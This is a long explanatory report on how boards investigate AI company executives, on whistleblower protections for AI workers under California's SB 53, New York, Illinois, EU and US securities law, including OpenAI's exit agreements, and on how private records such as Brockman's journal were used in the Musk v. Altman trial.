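Stanford University's trustees published findings about a leader who was still in office. In July 2023, four months before Altman's dismissal, they released a report by a panel of scientists on research papers co-written by the university's president, Marc Tessier-Lavigne. The panel found that he had not falsified data or known that others had, but that he had failed to decisively correct mistakes in the papers. He announced his resignation the same day.

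The trustees could truthfully have announced only that Tessier-Lavigne's conduct did not mandate removal. Instead, readers learned which charges had failed and which had held up. The detail was enough for people to believe that he had been cleared of the worst accusation, but he still lost the presidency. That gives a board that has already decided to keep its chief executive a reason to publish less.

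### Questions to ask about any review

- **Who hired the lawyers?** Find out who proposed the directors in charge, and whether the person under investigation can influence the firm's future work.
- **What did the directors ask?** "Did he break the law?" and "Can we believe him?" need different evidence.
- **What could the lawyers see?** Look for whose messages they searched, who refused an interview, and whether staff could speak while the accused had no power over their jobs.
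- **Is there a finding on each allegation?** It should come with the standard of proof and the accused person's answer. A verdict on the relationship as a whole is no substitute.
- **Who has read the findings?** A director who joins next year should be able to read them too.
- **What happened next?** Changes to pay, reporting lines or policies suggest what the directors believed, even when they do not publish it.

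A company can usually disclose basic facts about an investigation without exposing a witness or giving up privilege over the findings: who hired the lawyers, what they were asked to investigate and which directors have read the result. Legal risk is therefore a poor explanation for withholding these facts.

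## Taking concerns outside the company

An employee who disagreed with the new directors' review of Altman's dismissal, or whose own complaint they had not answered, could only take the matter outside OpenAI. Whistleblowing, an insider's disclosure of suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, has some legal protection in the United States. The amount of protection depends on who receives the information and what it reveals. A company can lawfully fire an employee for taking a complaint to someone the law doesn't cover, even if the complaint is true and serious.

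### Five places to go

| Recipient | What protects the employee | Main risk | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities regulator | Federal law against retaliation, and a ban on contracts that block reports | Most dangers from AI break no securities rule | Demand documents, fine the company, pay for information |
| State attorney general | State whistleblower laws | The law usually protects only reports of suspected illegality | Sue the company; protect a charity's assets |
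| Legislator | Patchy; federal law covers reports to Congress about fraud in listed companies | Publicity, with little protection if nobody broke a law | Hold hearings, request records, change the law |
| Court | In California, immunity from defamation suits over statements made in a case | The employee's name usually becomes public | Block a transaction, order disclosure |
| Press | Almost nothing in American statutes | Dismissal; lawsuits over secrets or defamation | Create public pressure within days |

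The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. But its rules cover what companies tell investors, so a chief executive who misleads the company's directors about a safety review doesn't break them unless he also misleads investors.

Attorneys general have wider powers. In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). She did not name any company. Her office can enforce the state's AI law as well as rules on data security, fraud and hacking.

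Legislators can act on complaints about conduct that breaks no law, but they do so slowly. Whistleblower Network News' *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2024) covers a Senate hearing with AI insiders on 17 September 2024. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, testified there that for long periods hundreds of the company's engineers could have bypassed its controls and stolen its most advanced models. A bill to protect people like him followed eight months later but has not become law.

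An employee can ask to file a friend-of-the-court brief in someone else's case without suing anyone herself. Federal trade-secret law lets her include confidential material in a court filing if she files it under seal.

Going to the press is the riskiest choice. Boeing fired two auditors who told a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in the company's financial controls. In 2011 a federal appeals court that covers California ruled that the law protecting corporate whistleblowers did not protect them, because it covers reports to federal agencies, members of Congress and supervisors, but not to journalists. Federal labour law lets most employees talk to reporters about pay and working conditions, but a model's test results don't fall into either category.

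### What it cost to criticise OpenAI

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked people leaving the company to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise it. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the terms that month. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her as writing that the agreement lasted for life and that even acknowledging its existence broke it.

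OpenAI's leverage came from separate equity documents, which let the company cancel even vested equity if employees did not sign a release after leaving. The release contained the promise of silence. Vox reported that OpenAI could also exclude former staff from its private share sales, and that it had given two of them seven days to decide whether to sign.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign the agreement. He said that the equity he was prepared to lose made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Someone in his position had to risk their equity to remain free to criticize OpenAI, and the amount at risk rose with the company's valuation.

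Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He wrote that the clause should never have been in its documents and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Vox then obtained more of the papers. Gizmodo reported that Altman, Kwon and Yoon had signed some of the provisions on cancelling equity, and that Lightcap had signed the non-disparagement agreement. A signature shows that Altman had the chance to read the clause, but he may not have read it, since chief executives sign many documents that lawyers put in front of them. Still, an outsider can check this dispute about his candour more easily than most of the directors' complaints, because it concerns papers with his name on them.

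On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company had released most past employees from the clause, except those whose agreements were mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. OpenAI dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and, in its message to former employees, quoted in *OpenAI Fallout*, said it would not enforce promises not to recruit its staff either. Former employees still had to keep OpenAI's confidential information secret.

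All of this took less than a week from Piper's first article.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements with staff. Besides objecting to the ban on criticism, they wrote in their letter that the agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them give up any reward for doing so.

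If the letter described the agreements correctly, OpenAI had a legal problem even without enforcing them. An SEC rule forbids impeding anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 because its exit agreements made employees waive whistleblower rewards, although the SEC knew of no case in which the waiver had stopped anyone from reporting.

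OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. This answered the objection to the ban on criticism better than the objection to requiring consent, because employees who have signed a contract forbidding them to go to the authorities may reasonably hesitate to rely on a policy that allows it.

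Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, took up the complaint and wrote to Altman about it. He later drafted a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers. His office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements as a reason for the bill.

### An open letter, a court brief and an archive

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. National Law Review describes them as whistleblowers who risked retaliation. Eleven had worked at OpenAI, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Six of the OpenAI signatories withheld their names, including four who still worked there.

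The signatories asked companies not to enforce non-disparagement agreements against risk-related criticism, to give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and to support open criticism. Their boldest request was that companies not punish employees who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. Any company would find that hard to accept, because each employee would judge for herself whether the channels had failed, and published information could not be made secret again. The signatories did, however, propose that employees avoid releasing trade secrets unnecessarily.

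The letter's main contribution was to explain a gap in the law, and it alleged no particular incident. The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were "insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline.

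In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the court in Musk's lawsuit to consider a brief opposing OpenAI's plan to end the nonprofit's control. They included Campbell, who testified at the trial a year later, as well as Kokotajlo, Saunders and two other signatories of the open letter. They argued that removing the nonprofit from control would violate OpenAI's mission, and recalled that the company's leaders had used the structure to recruit and reassure staff.

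This added evidence to what had been mostly an argument among lawyers. The twelve had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024 and could describe what its leaders had told them. One of them, Todor Markov, called Altman "a person of low integrity" in a sworn declaration and said he had lied to employees at a staff meeting about how much he knew of the exit agreements. Altman had already denied knowing, and Markov was by then working for Anthropic. Markov's opinion of Altman's integrity proves little, but other people who were at the meeting could confirm or dispute his account of what Altman said.

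OpenAI replied that the nonprofit would remain and its mission would not change. On 5 May it announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, following discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have stopped the plan. The brief may have helped, but so may many other things, including the open letter *Not for Private Gain*.

In June 2025, two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*. The archive collects public documents, press reports and statements by former staff about OpenAI's restructuring, its chief executive's integrity, its safety practices and its leaders' conflicts of interest. Most of this material was already public. The archive helps readers find it and see when each complaint first appeared, but they still have to trace each allegation to its original source.

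Later that year OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project in the Musk lawsuit. Tyler Johnston, who runs the group, said the company wanted records of the group's contacts with journalists, congressional offices and former employees about the restructuring. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind some of its critics. Johnston said his group had taken no money from Musk. A former employee who had spoken to the group in confidence would have had reason to worry, whatever OpenAI intended.

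### Whom California protects

California was the first state to pass a law covering AI whistleblowers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places further duties on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

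SB 53 fills part of the gap that the open letter described. A "covered employee" may report a danger even if nobody has broken a law, as long as she has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The definition of that risk has several parts:

- The company's model must foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
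- The harm must arise from a single incident.
- In that incident the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user.

A danger to 50 people therefore falls outside the definition, as does a model that might kill hundreds one at a time. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the definition also excludes a cyberattack of any size if a human directs the model. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, can cover a significant danger to one person.

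Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The institute thinks the phrase could include only the few people assigned to catastrophic risks, or a large share of a company's staff, since anyone working on information security helps to prevent the theft of a model. A court may have to decide which reading is right. An analysis by the California Legislature records that lawmakers removed contractors from the bill, although AI companies often hire contractors to test models.

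Other employees rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected legal violations. SB 53 helps them too, because it created new violations to report. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer must also follow its published safety framework and may not misrepresent whether it does. An engineer who sees a large developer skip a test that its framework requires can now report a violation of state law, which often wasn't possible before 2026.

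SB 53 protects disclosures to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not mention journalists or state legislators, and it does not specify whether a congressional office counts as a federal authority.

### The anonymous channel and the penalties

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. The company must update the employee who made the report every month, and must show the reports and its responses to officers and directors at least every quarter. It does not have to show them to an officer or director whom the report accuses.

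This rule puts employees' safety concerns before the directors without relying on the chief executive to pass them on, which OpenAI's old board badly needed. But the statute only excuses the company from sending its quarterly reports to the person accused. It does not bar that person from learning of the complaint some other way, or specify who should investigate.

An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has "reasonable cause" for that belief, which is harder to show. The institute notes that someone could properly report a sincere but poorly founded suspicion, lose her anonymity and have no protection under SB 53.

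If the company retaliates, her position in court is fairly good. She has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can order the company not to retaliate while the case continues, and can make it pay her legal fees if she wins.

The Institute for Law & AI gives the official penalty for retaliation as $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. Breaking SB 53's safety rules carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only the attorney general can sue for it. The institute worries more that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law. In that case, an employee's report could be fully protected, but the attorney general could do little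 about the danger.

Sophie Luskin also criticises SB 53 in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025), although she credits it with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to post notices at work explaining employees' rights. The public does not yet know how often employees have used the law, because the attorney general's first annual, anonymised figures on whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027.

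### Devin Kim's case against xAI

A lawsuit filed in June 2026 shows how much the wording of these laws matters. Devin Kim, an early engineer at Musk's company xAI, claims it fired him for raising safety concerns about its chatbot, Grok. According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), he says Musk expected proper safety testing but Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored those directions. Kim says Ba dismissed him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. xAI and its parent, SpaceX, did not immediately comment.

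The dismissal came several months before SB 53 took effect, so Kim probably has to rely on older law. To fit the general statute, he has to connect the danger he warned about to illegal acts. This may explain why his complaint says xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", with examples ranging from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. A covered employee who gave the same warning today could rely on the danger alone, if it was specific and large enough.

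Kim's account is one side of an employment dispute, and he now leads the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on such risks. But his case may test whether a warning about what a company is likely to do counts as a report of a violation, which matters to any safety researcher.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended act (New York State Senate, 2026) defines catastrophic risk as California's law does and bans the same kinds of false statement, but it contains no whistleblower protections.

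Lawmakers dropped that protection before the governor signed the act in December 2025. An earlier draft included it, with penalties of up to $10,000 per employee for retaliation, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. The signed version, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), has no such section. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) instead reports that the amendments of March 2026 removed it.

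AI workers in New York have more protection than this suggests. The state's general whistleblower law covers contractors and former employees, and it protects reports of illegal acts and of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. Workers normally have to try to tell their employer before going to a public body. The RAISE Act also gives them more violations to report, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reports that Attorney General James announced a unit to enforce the act in November 2026.

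Illinois followed California more closely. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a law that protects employees who raise safety concerns. It was signed in July 2026 and is also due to take effect in January. Large developers will need an anonymous channel with monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors, and covered employees may also use a state hotline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that those companies must hire independent auditors every year from 2028. Worried employees can then talk to an auditor who is already entitled to see the evidence.

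No federal statute specifically protects AI whistleblowers. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Grassley proposed in the U.S. Senate, would protect people who report security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, violations of federal law, or failures to deal with substantial and specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify. An employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back with double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

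Senators from both parties sponsored the bill in May 2025, and MeriTalk reported that a Republican and a Democrat would lead a version in the House. In June 2026 the bill was still in committee in the Senate. Cooley reports that the White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws. If Congress did that without passing Grassley's bill, covered employees in California could lose their protection for reporting dangers that don't involve breaking the law.

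### When European law allows a public disclosure

The European Union's whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, protects more people than any of the American laws. It covers contractors, shareholders, directors, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for a whistleblower's report. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025.

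The directive also protects some disclosures to the press. A whistleblower may go public if she has reported to the authorities, with or without telling her employer first, and nobody has taken appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She may go public at once if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that the authorities would probably do nothing or expose her to retaliation. The 2024 letter called for similar protection, but it would have let employees judge for themselves whether other channels had failed instead of setting a deadline.

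Each member state puts the directive into its own law, so it is most useful to staff who work in the EU, for example in Dublin or Paris. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but if her employer fires her for it, she will probably have to rely on American law. The directive also covers only breaches of EU rules, so it does not protect staff who report a danger or a lie that breaks none of them.

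### What Anthropic's listing adds for its staff

Now that Anthropic is a listed company, its employees have protections that OpenAI's lacked in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars listed companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected shareholder fraud or breaches of SEC rules. Employees can report to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress, and they need only a reasonable belief that a violation occurred. If they face retaliation, they must file a complaint with the Labor Department within 180 days.

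Suppose Anthropic told investors that a model had passed a safety test, and an employee knew it had failed. She could report this as possible securities fraud if the result would matter to investors. She could often argue that it would, because safety now affects an AI company's sales, legal risks and release dates. If the company had told investors nothing about the test, she would have a much weaker case, however dangerous the model was.

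The act also requires a listed company's audit committee to give employees a confidential, anonymous way to raise concerns about accounting and auditing. Only independent directors may sit on that committee, so these complaints can reach people who do not work for the chief executive. The requirement does not cover model safety, but a board could use the same channel for safety concerns.

The Dodd-Frank Act, a separate law passed in 2010, offers double back pay and a longer time to sue. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that it protects only those who have reported to the SEC. An employee who is fired after telling only her manager is therefore protected by Sarbanes-Oxley but not by Dodd-Frank. Dodd-Frank also covers private companies, so their staff have a particular reason to contact the SEC before they complain internally, or at the same time.

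### Testing four complaints about one chief executive

In a hypothetical example, two employees of a California AI company each have evidence against the chief executive and want to take it to the state's attorney general. The company is large enough for every part of SB 53 to apply. One employee tests models for dangerous capabilities and is clearly a covered employee, while the other is an accountant and is not.

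| Complaint | Does the law protect the tester? | Does the law protect the accountant? |
|---|---|---|
| He hid results showing that a model about to go on sale gives expert help in making a deadly virus | Yes, under SB 53 | Only if hiding them probably broke a law |
| The company announced on his orders that it had finished safety tests it had in fact skipped | Yes, under SB 53 | Yes, under the general law |
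| He told the board he had no stake in a supplier, but he owns a tenth of it | Not under SB 53; perhaps under another law | The same |
| He makes executives conflicting promises and sets them against one another | No | No |

In the hidden-risk case, the tester should say how many people the virus could kill, what the model adds to information already available elsewhere, and when the sale begins. Those facts show that the danger is specific, substantial and within the definition. Unlike the accountant, she does not have to show that the company broke a law, but she may be able to. If the company's published framework requires it to review such results before a release, concealing them is probably a breach, which she can report.

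SB 53 forbids the false announcement whether or not the model turns out to be safe. The company's defence would be that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable at the time, so the employees should record who knew about the skipped tests before the announcement. The subject of the lie also matters, because SB 53 would not apply if the company had falsely called its model the most accurate on the market, though consumer law might.

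SB 53's rule against false statements would be harder to apply if the chief executive had told the same lie only to his board. The rule covers statements by the *developer*, and its text is not limited to public ones. A lawyer could argue that a chief executive speaks for the company even in the boardroom. But the directors are part of the company too, and the Institute for Law & AI describes the rule as a ban on publishing false statements. The allegations about GPT-4 Turbo and the GPT-4 features both concern what Altman told colleagues or directors in private. It is doubtful that this part of SB 53 would apply to similar statements made now.

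In the case of the **undisclosed investment**, the chief executive lies to the people who supervise him about something they need to know. This resembles Toner's complaint about the OpenAI Startup Fund, though OpenAI says that Altman held that fund only temporarily. The investment has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, so SB 53 does not protect even the tester for reporting it. Other laws might. If the company is listed, it may have to disclose its dealings with a business that its chief executive partly owns, and Sarbanes-Oxley could apply if it leaves them out of its filings. If a charity controls the company, the attorney general can ask whether he has profited at the charity's expense. If neither is true, the employees may still have found a breach of his fiduciary duty, but California's general whistleblower law refers to statutes, rules and regulations, so it is uncertain whether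 it protects them for reporting such a breach.

The fourth complaint, about a pattern of manipulation, may be the most useful to a director, but it is the least protected. Breaking a promise to a colleague or telling two executives what each wants to hear is rarely illegal. Reporting such conduct to the directors instead of the attorney general would not make the report protected, because the general law protects internal reports only if they reveal a suspected violation.

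Most of what Murati gave OpenAI's directors in 2023 was of this kind. If an executive handed over the same material today and the chief executive fired her for it, she would need to show that a statute covers some of it. Her best chance would be the message about legal clearance to skip a safety review, if the company's published framework required that review. She would be better off reporting that incident separately from her complaints about the chief executive's character.

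## Using private records in court: the Musk v. Altman trial

A lawsuit can make documents public even when no whistleblower law would have protected an employee who disclosed them. Because Musk sued OpenAI, the public can read parts of Brockman's private journal and Murati's texts with Altman, and four of Altman's main critics have testified under oath. But Musk sued as a donor who believed OpenAI had misused his gifts. None of his claims depended on whether Altman had lied to the directors in 2023, and the jury decided only that Musk had sued too late.

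### What Musk claimed and what he wanted

Musk filed his first lawsuit in a California state court in February 2024, dropped it, and sued again in federal court that August. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers split the new case into two phases. The first dealt with the charity, and she left Musk's unfair competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims for the second.

In January 2026 the judge refused to end the case without a trial. Her order, published by FindLaw, left four claims standing against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman:

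- Breach of charitable trust: Musk said he had given money for a particular charitable purpose and OpenAI had used it for something else.
- Fraud: he said Altman and Brockman had assured him that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit while they secretly planned a for-profit.
- Constructive fraud: he said OpenAI had breached a duty it owed him as a donor. For this claim he did not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive him.
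- Unjust enrichment: he said the defendants had kept benefits that in fairness they should give back.

Microsoft still faced a claim that it had knowingly helped OpenAI breach its duties.

The two fraud claims never reached the jury. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, jurors had to consider two claims against OpenAI and its co-founders (breach of trust and unjust enrichment) and a separate question about Microsoft.

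Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Musk wanted the court to change OpenAI's structure, remove Altman and Brockman, and award damages that his side put in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He said the money should go to OpenAI's nonprofit. Four directors had tried to remove Altman in 2023, and now a donor was asking a judge to do it. OpenAI replied that Musk was acting out of jealousy and that it had spent his $38 million "exactly as intended".

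### Why a donor could sue alongside the attorney general

Someone who gives property for a charitable purpose can create a charitable trust, which obliges the recipient to use the property for that purpose. Traditionally, only the state attorney general could enforce one, because a charity that any member of the public could sue might spend its money on lawyers. When OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to rule for it without a trial, it relied on that tradition to argue that Musk had no right to sue. It also argued that his gifts had not created a trust.

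Gonzalez Rogers rejected the first argument by tracing how California's law had changed. In *Holt* (1964), the state's supreme court let trustees sue because they had a "sufficient special interest" in the charity. The court reasoned that attorneys general cannot police every charity, and that a charity has too few trustees for their lawsuits to overwhelm it. In 2005 a California appeals court let a donor sue the University of California, Los Angeles, over a professorship that the donor had paid for and the university had not properly filled. The 1959 edition of the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of the law that courts often follow, excluded donors from suing, but the 2012 edition lists them among those who may.

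OpenAI also pointed out that Musk had not paid it directly but through an affiliate of Y Combinator and through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at firms such as Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction and gives up ownership of the money, but can still recommend where it should go. In an earlier case, a federal appeals court had refused to let a donor sue the company that ran his fund over its fees. The judge distinguished that case because Musk was suing the charity that had received the money, and the funds had sent it there on his advice. If donors lost their right to sue by using an intermediary, she wrote, a large share of charitable trusts would become much harder to enforce.

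OpenAI's last objection was that it is a Delaware corporation, so California's rules on who may sue should not apply. The judge answered that OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California and did most of its work there.

Musk and OpenAI were still arguing about his right to sue after the trial had begun. On 30 April they filed briefs on whether OpenAI and Altman had "solicited" his donations, according to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026). Musk's lawyers argued that a statute lets donors sue if a charity asked for their money and then misused it.

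Under the judge's reasoning, a charity's leaders could be sued by donors as well as by the attorney general, who in California had declined to join Musk's case. This does not help employees or members of the public who gave nothing, and it covers how a charity uses its gifts, not whether its chief executive is honest with the board. The donor may also have other motives. Musk runs xAI, and OpenAI called the suit an attempt to undermine a competitor, Bloomberg Government reported.

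### How the journal reached the court

Lawyers can obtain a private diary through discovery, and it doesn't have the special protection given to conversations with one's lawyer. Brockman was a defendant, so Musk's lawyers could ask for his personal files as well as OpenAI's, and then question him about them in a deposition.

Documents that the parties exchange this way usually stay between them. They tend to become public when one side attaches them to a court filing, as Musk's lawyers did with the journal when opposing OpenAI's attempt to avoid a trial. The judge let the parties keep some material sealed, noting that much of it was unrelated to the motions, but said she would reconsider if they used the same documents at trial. Swift (2026), in *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk*, wrote that the newly public entries were likely to be a major problem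 for OpenAI and Microsoft.

### Two readings of the 2017 entries

Brockman wrote the disputed entries while OpenAI's founders were arguing about how to raise money and who would be in charge. In September 2017 he called the moment their only chance "to get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On 20 September Musk emailed that he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others firmly committed to staying. Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Brockman sent word through Zilis, who worked for Musk, that he would like to continue with the nonprofit.

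On 6 November, after a discussion with Sutskever, Brockman wrote that they "truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a public purpose. He continued, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected a nasty fight over any conversion and thought Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". He also wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

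Musk's lawyers read this as a confession that Brockman and Altman had reassured Musk to keep him donating while they planned a for-profit without him, and that Brockman knew this was wrong. At the trial, Molo quoted the billion-dollar entry back to Brockman and asked why he had not donated most of his OpenAI stake, by then worth almost $30 billion, to the nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

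Brockman defended the entries as private reservations about the change. Yuan (2026), in *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*, reports that Brockman testified he had never made a commitment to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. On this reading, he was considering a course of action and writing down why it troubled him.

The wording is more favorable to Brockman than the most-quoted fragments suggest. His line about a lie is conditional, and when he wrote that he could not say something, he may have been deciding not to say it. The message he sent through Zilis expressed a preference, not a promise, and in January 2018 he told Musk only that OpenAI would "try [its] best" to remain a nonprofit. OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit controlled, sixteen months after the November entries.

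The entries are still damaging, because someone can mislead a donor without promising anything. If Brockman "truly" wanted a for-profit in November, telling Musk in January about OpenAI's best efforts left out what Musk most wanted to know. The journal does not show whether Brockman changed his mind in between.

*What Will Take Me To $1B?* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Brockman wrote the billion-dollar entry just days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, but the judge dated it only to September 2017. In the same entry, Brockman considered "accepting Elon's terms", which sounds more like the negotiations before Musk's ultimatum than the reassurances after it. If he wrote the entry before reassuring Musk, it shows that he had money in mind, but not that he was contradicting something he had just told Musk.

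In January Judge Gonzalez Rogers had to decide only whether a jury could reasonably accept Musk's reading of the journal, not which of the two readings was right. At that stage she had to read the evidence in the way most favourable to him. Under California law, a promise counts as a false statement of fact if the person making it does not intend to keep it. OpenAI had argued that the assurances of 2017 and 2018 could not be fraudulent, but she answered that the journal "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". She relied on other evidence to consider whether Musk had believed the assurances and when he had realised they might be false.

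### What a private document can prove

American federal courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom that a lawyer offers to prove that what it says is true, because the other side may be unable to cross-examine the person who made it. Most disputes about private records concern the exceptions to this rule.

The broadest exception lets a party use an opponent's own words. Brockman was a defendant, so Musk's lawyers could offer his journal against him as proof of what he had written, even though he never meant anyone to read it. The exception works only against the person who wrote the words, or against an employer if the employee was writing about his job. OpenAI's structure was part of Brockman's job, so the entries could probably count against the company too. Altman's position is different because he did not write the journal and Brockman was not writing on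 his behalf. The judge was careful about this in January and drew an inference only about Brockman's intent.

Brockman could not use the same exception to introduce entries that helped him, because they were his own words and not an opponent's. He could insist that jurors hear the surrounding passage if a quotation was misleading without it. He could also rely on an exception for statements about a person's state of mind at the time of writing. Under that exception, he could use an entry such as "we truly want the b-corp" to prove what he wanted that day, but not to prove what somebody had said at a meeting the week before, because that would be a memory.

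Business records have their own exception to the hearsay rule. Someone with knowledge of the event must have made the record at about the time it happened, as a regular part of the organisation's work, and nothing about the record should suggest that it is unreliable. Minutes of the Deployment Safety Board would probably qualify, but an email does not qualify just because an employee sent it from the office. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943) the Supreme Court kept out a railway's report of a collision because the company had made it mainly for use in lawsuits rather than for running the railway. Sutskever's memo has a similar weakness, because it was a one-off document that he wrote to argue for a particular view.

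Much of the memo also repeats what Murati told Sutskever, and sometimes what others had told her. Each of these statements needs its own exception to the hearsay rule. Musk's lawyers could have argued that Sutskever and Murati were senior OpenAI employees discussing their work, so their words could be used against the company. OpenAI could have answered that one executive's complaints about another are not statements by the company. Either way, the lawyers' argument would not cover the story about Altman's earlier job at Y Combinator.

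A lawyer can more easily get a second-hand memo before a jury by offering it to prove something other than the truth of its contents. If the question is why the directors acted, what they had been told before they voted matters even if it was inaccurate. A judge can admit the memo for that purpose and instruct jurors not to treat it as proof that Altman lied. Jurors may find that instruction hard to follow, so a judge can also exclude the memo if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence.

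Another rule limited what evidence about 2023 could prove about 2017. Lawyers may not argue that because someone lied on one occasion, he probably lied on another. But they may challenge a witness's honesty, so once Altman had testified, Musk's side could question him about particular acts of dishonesty, and people who knew him could give an opinion of his truthfulness. Jurors could consider this when deciding whether to believe his testimony.

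The table shows what the court did with some of the documents.

| Document | What the court did | What it could help to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman's journal | The judge relied on it in January; jurors heard entries in May | What Brockman wanted and intended in 2017 |
| Altman's and Brockman's assurances to Musk | The judge relied on them in January | That they gave the assurances, whether or not they meant them |
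| A 2018 email by Kevin Scott of Microsoft, wondering whether "the big OpenAI donors" knew of its commercial plans | The judge relied on it in January | That Microsoft may have known donors would object |
| An article that Toner co-wrote | The judge let lawyers ask her about it | What Toner thought |
| A Wall Street Journal report | The judge excluded testimony quoting it | Nothing, because no witness had written it |
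| Sutskever's memo about Brockman | A magistrate judge made Sutskever hand it over | Nothing by that order alone |

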